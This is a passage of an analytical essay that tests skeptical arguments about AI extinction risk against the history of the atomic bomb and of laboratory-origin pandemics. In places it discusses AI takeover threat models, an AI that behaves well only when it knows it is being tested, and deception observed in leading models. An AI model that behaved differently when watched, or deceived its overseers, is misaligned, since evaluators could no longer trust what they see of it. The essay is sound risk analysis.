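This is a request for stage 2, a process that could work, for the final step. Marcus asks for much the same thing. Defenders often answer that you can be sure a much better chess player will beat you without knowing which moves they will play. Kaveh thinks the comparison is misleading because a chess player doesn't have to mine, ship or hide anything. That seems a good reason to doubt extinction by 2030, but a weaker reason to doubt it over a century, since a system that people already trusted and that ran much of their industry would have less to hide.

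The commenter who listed the nuclear tests drew a similar distinction between a bomb and the end of the world. Someone in 1943 who claimed to know that a bomb of at least a teraton (a trillion tons of TNT) would probably arrive by 1949 would have been right that atomic bombs were coming but badly wrong about their size. Bombs grew by only about three orders of magnitude before designers stopped, and the largest ever tested was about 20,000 times smaller than a teraton. The commenter expects AI to level off too, and says this view requires that extra computing power eventually stops adding much intelligence and that no amount of intelligence is enough to reliably manipulate people or break into well-designed computers. These are also claims about mechanisms, and nobody has demonstrated them.

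### Probabilities without a theory

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most careful version of the counter in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They ask how a forecaster could justify a figure such as 10% to someone who doubted it. One way is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction has no useful reference class, or set of comparable past cases. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable model, as a poker player calculates odds from the cards in the deck, but nobody has such a model of AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, and experts' judgments differ by orders of magnitude.

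Narayanan and Kapoor do rely on past technologies to predict AI's general effects. In their 2025 essay, they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. *ai is not normal technology* (2026) objects that AI's impacts could be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. Expecting AI to behave like past technologies is also in some tension with saying that AI extinction resembles nothing in the past. But Narayanan and Kapoor offer the comparison with electricity as a guide to the most typical outcome and attach no probability to it.

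Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids. They accept that scientists can estimate the risk even though nobody has ever seen an asteroid destroy a civilization. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate how often large ones happen. Using data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions about physics, scientists can then work out how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works only because an asteroid impact is a purely physical system, whereas the risk from AI depends on technological progress and governance.

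So they seem to require stage 3 and a theory good enough to connect the steps. They don't require stage 4, since they accept the asteroid estimate and grant at the start of the essay that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late.

A 1939 forecast of the atomic bomb would probably not have met Narayanan and Kapoor's standard. Physicists could count the neutrons released by fission, but whether anyone would build a bomb by 1945 also depended on engineering, money and the course of a war, and no similar weapon existed to serve as a reference class. Any probability would have been largely a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, because they don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise, only to using guesses to justify policies that restrict people's freedom. The American government first responded to the uranium warnings by setting up a small committee, and nobody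 had to believe a particular probability to think that worthwhile.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a forecaster's track record could replace a justification, because scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating tiny risks. In their example, the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a common one, they calculate that each forecaster would have to make roughly a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the better one would score higher.

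But that calculation assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck on the questions where they agreed would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event less likely than 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Exaggeration is therefore easier to detect than the calculation suggests. A more serious problem, which they also raise, is that someone who judges rare events well in other fields might still judge AI extinction badly.

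Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides, and asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk, and why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Their answer, in a footnote about forecasts, is that people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence about how large the risk is.

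### Calling the risk speculative

In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with nuclear weapons. They call a risk speculative if people don't know whether it is really zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is different, because no amount of measurement will show that the chance of it was zero all along. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions, in the same category as the asteroid.

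This distinction is useful, but it compares AI before anyone knows whether the danger is real with nuclear weapons after everyone knows. In 1933 the atomic bomb was a speculative risk by the same definition. Nobody knew whether a chain reaction was possible, and the answer depended on facts about atomic nuclei that experiments established within ten years. The fact that a risk is speculative is a good reason to do the experiments, but not much reason to expect reassuring results.

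Narayanan and Kapoor don't dismiss AI extinction as absurd. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warns institutions against "the false comfort of prediction" and says they will have to react to effects that nobody foresaw. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* nevertheless rejects their separate category for speculative risks and their view that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment.

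### Waiting for a demonstration

No one can demonstrate human extinction in advance, so a skeptic who requires stage 4 will never accept a warning of it in time. This is as true of nuclear war as of AI. The mechanism demonstrated for nuclear weapons destroys cities, but scientists have never observed a nuclear winter, the worldwide cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* argues that disruption from AI resembles the uncertain, cascading effects of a nuclear winter more than the sudden effects of a nuclear attack.

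In 2017, Yudkowsky argued against people who thought it too early to work on AI safety. He said that waiting for a clear sign is a mistake, even if the sign is something less than disaster. Visible smoke, he observed, is a more reliable sign of fire than a ringing alarm. But when the alarm rings, people know that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

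Yudkowsky expected AI to produce many warning signs but no alarm, because people would be able to explain away every sign. Even the people developing a technology can misjudge how soon it will arrive. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky also described a panel of eminent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that human-level AI was very distant. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

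His argument is about when powerful AI will arrive and gives no reason to think that such AI would be deadly. It counts against the mechanism test only if the demonstration skeptics are waiting for would come too late or convince too few people. The history of the bomb gives mixed evidence on this. In early 1939, six years before Hiroshima, physicists in several countries accepted within weeks that uranium nuclei split, because any well-equipped laboratory could repeat the experiment. Most other people learned only in August 1945, from newspapers, that atomic weapons existed.

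### Testing the steps without the disaster

Skeptics can answer that they don't need to wait, because researchers can test stages 2 and 3 without risking a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay that research can show whether the assumptions behind the misalignment argument hold for the systems people are building. In their example, if a robot told to fetch paper clips from a store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paper clips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted a similar system with something important. They treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, and think defenders have an advantage because defenders can examine a system's internal workings.

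They have since begun to test whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, one of the steps that worries defenders most. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and say they take self-improving AI seriously. They plan to run these trials regularly, partly to get early warning. In the first trials, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The three researchers still regard alignment as only one defense among several, and think that resilience, which they call the most neglected of these defenses today, must become central.

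This is a much better position than asking for proof and doing nothing in the meantime, but it has two problems that the physicists of 1939 didn't face. First, an AI system that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only then, whereas uranium behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. Second, nobody can use less capable systems to test the last step, in which a far more capable system defeats attempts to stop it. Good results on the earlier steps would make extinction less likely, but bad results wouldn't answer Kaveh's question about the killing.

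Testing also helps only if people say beforehand which results would change their minds. Gyges does this to some extent, and calls the energy argument the weakest of the arguments for calm. If future AI needed far less electricity, Gyges would start to worry about systems improving themselves quickly.

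## What physicists knew and said about atomic energy, 1903 to 1945

In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a sample of radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings. Nothing was burning, so the heat had to come from inside the atoms. Rutherford and Soddy estimated that a gram of radium gives off at least 63 kilojoules a year (Kragh 2012, *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*). A gram of coal gives off about 30 kilojoules when burned, while radium keeps giving off heat for centuries.

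In a 1903 paper quoted in Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, Rutherford and Soddy called the energy in the atom "enormous compared with that rendered free in ordinary chemical change" and saw no reason to think that only radioactive elements had it. So physicists had measured this energy for radium and inferred that all other elements had it too.

The trouble was that radium gives off its energy so slowly. A gram takes a year to supply 63 kilojoules, enough to bring a small cup of water to the boil. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how scientists reacted to the splitting of uranium, shows that Soddy understood this early. In 1903 he called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might only need a detonator. By 1904 he was also explaining that radium differs from an ordinary explosive because when one atom breaks up, it doesn't set off the next.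 Physicists took another 35 years to find an atom that does set off others when it breaks up.

H. G. Wells ignored this difficulty in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which scientists learn to produce radioactivity artificially in 1933 and atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities in a war in 1956. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* quotes his description of humanity as "a sleeper who handles matches in his sleep and wakes to find himself ablaze".

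Rutherford answered Wells almost at once, pointing out in an April 1914 lecture that radioactive decay is spontaneous and that every attempt to change its rate had failed. Controlling it, as Wells's bombs required, did "not at present seem at all promising". Soddy accepted the same facts in a lecture the following year. The energy existed, he said, but people did "not yet" know how to release it. The two men disagreed about how much to expect from the future, and no experiment of the time could settle the question.

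### Rutherford's "moonshine"

By 1933 physicists could change one element into another. Rutherford had done it in 1919 by firing particles from a radioactive source at nitrogen. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's Cambridge laboratory, split lithium nuclei with protons accelerated in a machine. James Chadwick discovered the neutron in the same laboratory that year. One British newspaper said the lithium experiment promised the "complete abolition of irksome manual labour".

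Badash and colleagues think irritation at this sort of thing probably provoked Rutherford's remark to the British Association on September 11, 1933. What he said depends on who reported it:

- The New York Times had him dismissing anyone who thought people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".
- The Times of London, which *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes at length, had him explaining that a proton could release much more energy than it carried, but that on average "we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". Anyone who looked for a source of power there was talking moonshine.
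- Nature, summarizing the speech five days later, called such expectations "the merest moonshine".
- Arthur Eve's 1939 biography has a passage without the word "moonshine", which may come from another occasion. In it Rutherford says of controlling atomic energy for commercial use, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so."

The first two versions are about existing methods and were true, but Eve's, the only one containing the word "ever", was false. The qualifications also disappeared quickly. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a wire report printed in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian two days after the speech, said only that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

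Rutherford's reasoning about the existing method is easy to check, using figures he gave in a 1936 lecture. Physicists measure the energy of single particles in millions of electron volts, or MeV. A split lithium nucleus releases about 17 MeV, but only about one proton in 100 million splits one. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Accelerate 100 million protons to 1 MeV each. This takes 100 million MeV, even if the accelerator wastes nothing.
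2. One of them splits a lithium nucleus, which releases 17 MeV.
3. Divide what goes in by what comes out. The experimenter has spent about six million times as much energy as the lithium released.

Slower protons don't help. At 0.02 MeV each, the protons would still take in over 100,000 times as much energy as the reactions released if the hit rate stayed the same, and in fact it falls. At 1 MeV, breaking even would require about one proton in 17 to succeed, which is six million times the actual hit rate. Ernest Lawrence, who was building accelerators in Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the problem was "purely a matter of marksmanship".

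So Rutherford was right by a huge margin about firing protons at lithium. Europhysics News (2011) makes the same point, that his remark holds for single reactions but not for a chain reaction. His arithmetic assumed that every projectile had to be supplied with energy from outside, which a chain reaction doesn't require.

The New York Herald Tribune ran the Associated Press story under a cruder headline, "Atom-Powered World Absurd, Scientists Told". In the story, several American scientists agreed with Rutherford, including the Columbia physicist I. I. Rabi. H. H. Sheldon, who chaired the physics department at New York University, disagreed because he was unwilling to believe that scientists had finished discovering new principles. This was the best objection anyone made, but he didn't suggest what the new principle might be.

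### Did Rutherford mean it?

The historian of science John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford didn't believe his own reassurances. According to *Advent calendar #23*, Jenkin thinks Rutherford knew that neutrons might release atomic energy, foresaw a dreadful weapon, and tried to postpone it by playing down the prospect.

In 1916, during the First World War, Rutherford told a public meeting he hoped nobody would learn to release atomic energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he took aside Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, and suggested that experiments on nuclei might someday matter to the country's defense. Hankey later confirmed the story and believed Rutherford was serious. Badash and colleagues find it hard to tell whether his suggestion was intuition or idle chatter.

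Other evidence counts against Jenkin. If Rutherford reassured the public but worried in private, his private remarks should sound more worried than his public ones. But in 1922 he wrote to an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that if atoms could disintegrate in that way it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet", and that he slept soundly. When Szilard came to see him with an early scheme for a chain reaction, Rutherford complained about its impracticality to the first person he met in the corridor. He had also publicly doubted the prospects for atomic power long before Hitler became chancellor. Evening Star's *The Power of the Atom* (1923) summarizes an interview from that year in which he said that apart from uranium and thorium the elements had reached a final equilibrium and could not be made to work.

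In his 1936 lecture he even pointed to a possible route to atomic energy. He said that slow neutrons were extraordinarily effective at transforming nuclei, which opened up new possibilities if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity using little energy. It would be odd to announce this if he was trying to hide the idea.

Rutherford probably suspected more than he usually said, but it seems much less likely that he deliberately concealed his views for years. If Jenkin is right, though, Rutherford's public reassurances did not reflect his private beliefs, and he should not be used, as he usually is, as an example of a great expert who failed to see a danger. A newspaper reader in 1933 could not have known whether he had missed the danger or was keeping his suspicions private.

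### Millikan, Einstein and Bohr

People often list other eminent doubters alongside Rutherford. The others did have doubts, but about different things and mostly before anyone knew that uranium could split.

Robert Millikan, the Nobel laureate who led Caltech, was the most confident that atomic energy posed no danger. In 1927 the bishop of Ripon suggested, not quite seriously, that physicists and chemists take a ten-year holiday so that human relations could catch up with science. Millikan was furious with the bishop and even more with Soddy, whom he blamed for raising a "hobgoblin". He argued in 1928 that only the heavy, radioactive elements would release energy by breaking up, and that these made up less than 1% of all matter. In 1930 he said he was convinced that the creator had put "some fool-proof elements into his handiwork" and that people were powerless to do titanic physical damage.

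Of the famous doubts about atomic energy, Millikan's best deserves its reputation. His data were sound, but his conclusion didn't follow from them. One percent of the earth's crust is an enormous amount of material, and he ignored the energy that light elements release when they combine. His belief in a foolproof universe wasn't based on physics.

When Albert Einstein visited Pittsburgh in December 1934, a local newspaper announced that he had "spiked" the hope of atomic energy. Newsweek later recalled that he had compared the effort to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds. Rutherford had made the same argument about hit rates, and both men were right about the methods they were considering.

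In January 1936 Niels Bohr said of harnessing atomic energy that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". He still had doubts after the discovery of fission, but they were narrower. In April 1939 he told colleagues in Princeton that making a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country", because nobody could otherwise separate enough uranium-235. He was roughly right about the effort, since the American project eventually cost two billion dollars.

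There were optimists too. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau reportedly said in 1934 that if anyone found a reaction which neutrons started and which released more neutrons, "one is all set". In his 1935 Nobel lecture Frédéric Joliot expected that scientists would learn to produce explosive chain reactions. Neither could name a material in which this would happen. Badash and colleagues conclude that nearly all the optimism rested on making known processes more efficient, and that almost nobody expected a new phenomenon. (The German chemist Ida Noddack did suggest in 1934 that uranium might break into large pieces, but other scientists paid little attention.)

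### Szilard's search

Szilard had read Wells's novel in Berlin in 1932 and regarded it as fiction. In *Reminiscences* (Szilard 1968), transcribed from tapes made around 1960, he recalls reading Rutherford's remark in a London newspaper and thinking about it as he walked the streets. While crossing at a traffic light, he realized that if some element absorbed one neutron and gave out two, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction.

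Writers, including Russell, usually date Szilard's idea of a neutron chain reaction to September 12, the day after Rutherford's speech. Szilard gives no exact date. In Badash and colleagues' account, he first took Rutherford a scheme that used protons and helium nuclei, and may have turned to neutrons only after Rutherford threw him out. The idea certainly came early, but the evidence doesn't establish that it came the day after the speech.

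The idea was also incomplete, because he had described what a suitable element would do without knowing whether one existed. His first candidate was beryllium. According to published atomic masses, a beryllium nucleus weighed more than the pieces it could break into, so it should release energy if a neutron made it break up. But the physicist Hans Bethe found that the published mass of helium, one of those pieces, was wrong. With the correct mass, the breakup would release no energy.

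In March 1934 Szilard applied for a patent that set out the laws of a chain reaction, including that a lump of material must exceed a critical size. An early version mentioned uranium and thorium as elements that could release energy by breaking up, though he didn't foresee how uranium would do it. Other parts of the patent relied on particles made of several neutrons, which nobody had observed. He assigned the patent to the British Admiralty because this was the only way to keep it secret, and warned the government of a small but real chance of explosives thousands of times as powerful as ordinary bombs.

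Leo Szilard wanted to test all 92 elements one after another, and thought it would cost £2,000 (about $10,000 at the time). The physicists he approached weren't interested. Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed.

Weart points out in *Scientists with a secret* that the British physicists thought Szilard's proposed mechanisms unworkable, and that they were right about the ones he had in mind. They also suspected him of patenting his ideas for profit. Szilard wrote in 1935 that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action".

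Physicists split uranium in 1934, when Fermi's group in Rome bombarded it with neutrons. The group detected several new kinds of radioactivity, which they and almost everyone else attributed to elements heavier than uranium. For four years some of the world's best radiochemists studied the products of fission without recognizing them. Nobody could have used this evidence to demonstrate that uranium could be split, because they had misread it.

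Szilard's last candidate was indium, which became radioactive in puzzling ways. He spent two weeks on it in Rochester, New York, and found an ordinary explanation. On December 21, 1938, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work.

That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium is a little over half as heavy as uranium, so the uranium nuclei had apparently broken in two. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas how this could happen and calculated that each split would release about 200 MeV. Szilard heard the news in January, and on the 26th he cabled London to disregard his letter.

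The person who had worked hardest on the warning gave it up just as it was about to come true. He had good reason, because he had searched for five years and found two wrong candidates. Someone who revised their view based on his results in December 1938 would have become less worried.

### How a chain reaction works

Fission, as Frisch named the splitting, differed from earlier nuclear reactions because it could produce the neutrons needed to keep it going. Suppose that two of the neutrons released by each split go on to split other uranium nuclei. One split then leads to two, then four, then eight. After 10 doublings there are about a thousand splits in a generation, and after 20 about a million. After 80, the total across all generations is roughly 2.4 × 10²⁴, about the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

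Each generation takes around a hundred-millionth of a second, so 80 generations take less than a millionth of a second. More than 99.9% of the splits happen in the last ten generations. Splitting a whole kilogram of uranium would release as much energy as about 20,000 tons of TNT, although in a real bomb the uranium flies apart before most of it has split.

In a chain reaction, the experimenter has to spend energy only on producing the first neutron. Neutrons also have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them as they repel protons. Rutherford's calculation, though correct, therefore no longer applied.

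For a chain reaction, more than one of the secondary neutrons from each split must, on average, cause another split. Neutrons can escape through the surface of the uranium or be absorbed by impurities. A bigger lump loses a smaller share through its surface, which is why there is a critical size. The uranium itself can also absorb neutrons without splitting. Over 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which mostly does this, and only 0.7% is uranium-235, which splits readily. Each split releases about 2.5 secondary neutrons on average, so a chain reaction can lose up to 1.5 of them and still continue, but in January 1939 nobody knew whether the figure was 2.5 or zero.

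### Fermi's 10 percent

Physicists changed their minds about fission quickly. When Luis Alvarez told Robert Oppenheimer about it in Berkeley, Oppenheimer offered a proof that it was impossible. A few hours later Oppenheimer saw the pulses from splitting nuclei on Alvarez's instrument. Within minutes he was suggesting that fission should also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs. Niels Bohr struck his forehead and said that they had all been fools not to see fission sooner.

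Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep any work on secondary neutrons secret. He asked Rabi to put this to Fermi, who by then was also at Columbia. Rabi reported back that Fermi had said "Nuts!" Rabi then asked Fermi what he meant by a "remote possibility", and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a 10% chance of dying, he would get excited about it.

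Szilard gave this account about twenty years later, so the exact words may not be reliable. Badash and colleagues treat "Nuts!" as a reply to the proposal for secrecy, which Fermi thought was an attack on the openness of science. If they are right, Fermi may never have meant that a chain reaction was a crazy idea. About three weeks after the remark, a science writer quoted him as saying that the possibility of a chain reaction was certainly present.

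Weart reports that Fermi thought a splitting nucleus was unlikely to release enough neutrons to keep the reaction going. This is the kind of physical argument that could justify Fermi's 10% estimate, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspected he lacked one.

There was a good argument for expecting fission to release at least some neutrons. Heavy nuclei need proportionally more neutrons than lighter ones, so the fragments of a uranium nucleus start with too many. A nucleus of uranium-235 that has absorbed a neutron contains 144 neutrons. If it splits into barium and krypton, the most common stable forms of those elements contain only 130 in total, which leaves 14 to spare. Szilard saw at once that some of the surplus should escape. But the fragments can also get rid of surplus neutrons by turning them into protons, as physicists had seen many nuclei do, so the argument didn't show how many would escape.

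Then enough of them had to survive. Someone who thought it 50% likely that neutrons came out, and 20% likely that they would then be numerous enough for a chain reaction in ordinary uranium, would arrive at 10%. Frisch was more pessimistic at first. When a colleague in Copenhagen suggested a chain reaction, he reasoned that deposits of uranium ore would not exist if one were possible. (The ore survives because uranium-238 and other materials absorb too many of the neutrons.)

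A chain reaction in natural uranium and graphite turned out to be only barely possible. The best arrangement produces about 1.1 new splits for each split. If uranium released 10% fewer neutrons, the reactor that Fermi later built could not have worked, although a bomb made of pure uranium-235 still could have. Given the surplus neutrons, putting the chance of a chain reaction at 10% was perhaps somewhat low, but it was defensible because the margin was so narrow and nobody had yet measured it.

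Calling 10% "remote" is harder to defend, and Rabi's objection doesn't depend on the estimate being wrong. Szilard said that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. They could have agreed on 10% and still disagreed about everything they should do next. (Rabi, who saw the problem immediately, was the same man who had sided with Rutherford in 1933.)

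The experiment that answered the question cost little. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend and rented a gram of radium. He and Walter Zinn placed it in a block of beryllium, which gives off slow neutrons when radium's rays strike it. Szilard had discovered this in 1934 while pursuing his mistaken idea about beryllium. The slow neutrons went into uranium, so any fast neutrons that came out had to come from fission. On March 3, 1939, after one afternoon's work, they saw fast neutrons. Fermi's team confirmed the result by another method, and Fermi took part in the work from then on.

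### From neutrons to a bomb

The Columbia physicists estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Fermi was outvoted and agreed to delay publication, but Joliot's group in Paris had also found neutrons and published in March. Szilard had written to warn them in February, but they assumed he spoke only for himself and thought industrial power was a much nearer prospect than a weapon.

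On April 22 they published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split, which was too high but had a greater effect than any warning. Two days later, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. Within a week, British ministers were trying to obtain Belgian uranium, and German officials had decided at a conference to secure all the uranium in Germany.

Little of this yet concerned a practical bomb, because most people assumed one would need tons of natural uranium. In August 1939, Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that a bomb might destroy a port but could prove too heavy for an airplane. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, thought nobody could make such a bomb. Roosevelt's advisory committee promised $6,000, mainly for graphite, but the money didn't arrive until 1940. Szilard later found it incredible that nobody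 in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

In spring 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of pure uranium-235. Their calculation revived the British work and then the American work. That spring the Princeton physicist Louis Turner pointed out that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into another element, plutonium, which might work equally well in a bomb. On December 2, 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago started, controlled and stopped a chain reaction in a pile of graphite and uranium. The first bomb, which used plutonium, exploded in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later used uranium-235, in a design nobody had tested.

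### The two rules at five dates

Wells's novel warned that people would be able to build atomic bombs and destroy cities with them. The results below are from applying the absurdity test and the mechanism test to that warning at five dates. The stages, described earlier, are a known source of energy (1), a conceivable process (2), observed steps (3) and the whole process working (4).

| Date | What physicists had | Stage | Absurdity test | Mechanism test |
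|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | The heat of radium, and no way to speed up its release | 1 | Most people reject the warning; Soddy does not | Reject |
| September 1933 | Lithium split at an enormous loss; Szilard's idea, at most, with no element to try it on | Between 1 and 2 | Most people reject it | Reject |
| December 1938 | Beryllium and indium ruled out; barium found in uranium but not yet announced | Between 1 and 2 | Most people reject it | Reject |
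| March 1939 | Fission confirmed and secondary neutrons observed | 3 for a chain reaction, though not for every step of a bomb | Opinion divided | Accept, unless it requires more than a chain reaction |
| December 1942 | A working chain reaction | 4 for a chain reaction, 3 for a bomb | The few who know accept it | Accept, unless it requires an actual explosion |

The skeptics' reply that the fear of atomic bombs rested on measurements is correct from 1939 on, including for the letter to Roosevelt. It is wrong for 1933, when anyone applying the mechanism test would have rejected a warning that proved right. They would have kept rejecting it for five more years, then accepted it within three months. Nothing in the trend before December 1938 suggested that this change was coming, and the most relevant recent news, about indium, suggested the opposite.

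Whether the evidence in 1933 justified rejecting the warning depends on what rejecting it means. In the New York Times version of his remarks, Rutherford said that nobody knew how to make a bomb, which was accurate. In Eve's version he said that nobody ever would, which went beyond the evidence, because failing to find a mechanism is strong evidence against one only if people have searched most of the places where it might be. Szilard had wanted to search 92 elements and had looked closely at very few.

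Waiting until 1939 may have done little harm. The six years left before Hiroshima were enough for the United States to build a bomb before Germany could. It is also unclear what anyone should have done earlier. Banning research with beryllium would have achieved nothing, and banning all nuclear physics would have stopped much useful work because of a novel and a conjecture. Even Szilard's modest survey might have done harm, because it would have included uranium. It might have revealed fission in 1935 or 1936 and given Germany several more years to work on it before the war.

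But waiting meant losing the chance to prepare before the race began. Once a result satisfied the mechanism test, every competent government could also see where to start, and Germany and Britain were acting on it within days. Szilard had proposed an agreement on secrecy in 1935, when there was nothing to keep secret and no competition to publish first. When he tried again in 1939, he had a few weeks to persuade laboratories in several countries, and physicists in Paris published anyway. An earlier agreement might well have failed too, since most physicists found secrecy alien. Still, discussing one would have cost almost nothing, and the survey would have cost £2,000. Precautions that cheap could have been worth taking if there was even a small chance that the danger was real, which is a much weaker condition than a demonstrated mechanism.

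## What experts said about laboratory-made pandemics before and after COVID-19

Defenders of the AI extinction claim sometimes cite laboratory-made pandemics as a second precedent, alongside the atomic bomb. They say that before COVID-19, most people would have dismissed the idea that a laboratory could cause a pandemic, and then one may have done so. This argument often conflates two kinds of pandemic. In an engineered pandemic, the pathogen is one that people deliberately altered or built. A laboratory-origin pandemic begins with a release from research or vaccine work, whether or not anyone altered the pathogen. For example, a technician who caught an unmodified bat virus from a sample could start one by infecting people outside the laboratory.

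US rules make a similar distinction. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the health department defines an "enhanced" pathogen as a dangerous pathogen that has been made more transmissible or more virulent. The definition excludes pathogens that circulate in nature, however dangerous.

A pandemic in 1977 very probably came from a laboratory, but nobody has confirmed that any pandemic was engineered.

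### The influenza of 1977

H1N1 influenza viruses circulated in people for about four decades after the 1918 pandemic, then disappeared in 1957 when another type replaced them. In May 1977, H1N1 reappeared in northeastern China. It soon reached the Soviet Union and then spread around the world. Most people who fell ill were under about 21, since older people had been exposed to the virus before and had some immunity.

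The genes of the 1977 influenza virus were almost identical to those of viruses collected in 1950. Influenza viruses make copying errors as they multiply, so a strain that had been infecting people or animals for those 27 years should have looked quite different from its ancestor. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin* concludes that the virus had been in storage until about a year before anyone detected it, and that it most likely escaped through a laboratory accident or a trial of a live vaccine.

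*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence for the vaccine explanation. A live vaccine contains a weakened virus, and many of the 1977 samples were sensitive to temperature, which is typical of viruses being weakened for a vaccine. Other samples were not, so the virus may have escaped partway through the process. Vaccine makers also had a motive for working with old strains. In 1976 a swine flu outbreak at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, led to a large American vaccination program, and a Chinese or Soviet facility may have thawed a strain from around 1950 in response.

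If that is what happened, the 1977 pandemic would strictly speaking be an engineered one, because people had altered the virus. But they would have been trying to make it milder, so it would be odd to count the pandemic as proof that people were right to fear deliberately enhanced pathogens.

Experts at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting had warned of something similar a year earlier, in April 1976. They ended their report by urging extreme caution in making live vaccines from the New Jersey virus, because the vaccines might spread to people or animals with no immunity. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006) explains that they were responding to reports that several investigators outside Western Europe planned to develop such vaccines. The strain that spread was a different one, but the experts clearly didn't think it absurd that vaccine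 research could start an epidemic.

Experts were slower to acknowledge publicly that it had happened. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied an accident. Dhawan and colleagues say that Western scientists avoided the subject to protect scientific cooperation during the Cold War, and they date wide acceptance of the laboratory explanation to 2009 or 2010, although the 2006 paper had already blamed "human negligence". So for about thirty years, someone who relied on experts' public statements could easily have thought that no laboratory had ever caused a pandemic.

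Smaller accidents were better known. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths. In 1955, polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California still contained live virus and led to 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths. In 1979, anthrax from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and a Russian president admitted the cause only thirteen years later. The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China in 2003 and 2004.

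By then influenza researchers discussed a laboratory-origin pandemic as an ordinary hazard. In 2005 a testing program accidentally sent H2N2 influenza, to which people born after 1968 had no immunity, to laboratories in 18 countries, and health authorities told them to destroy it. When a new pandemic began in 2009, *From where did the 2009 'swine-origin' influenza A virus (H1N1) emerge?* openly considered whether the virus had come from a laboratory and cited 1977 as a precedent. (It probably hadn't. Later genetic work traced it to pigs in Mexico.)

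### The dispute over altered bird flu

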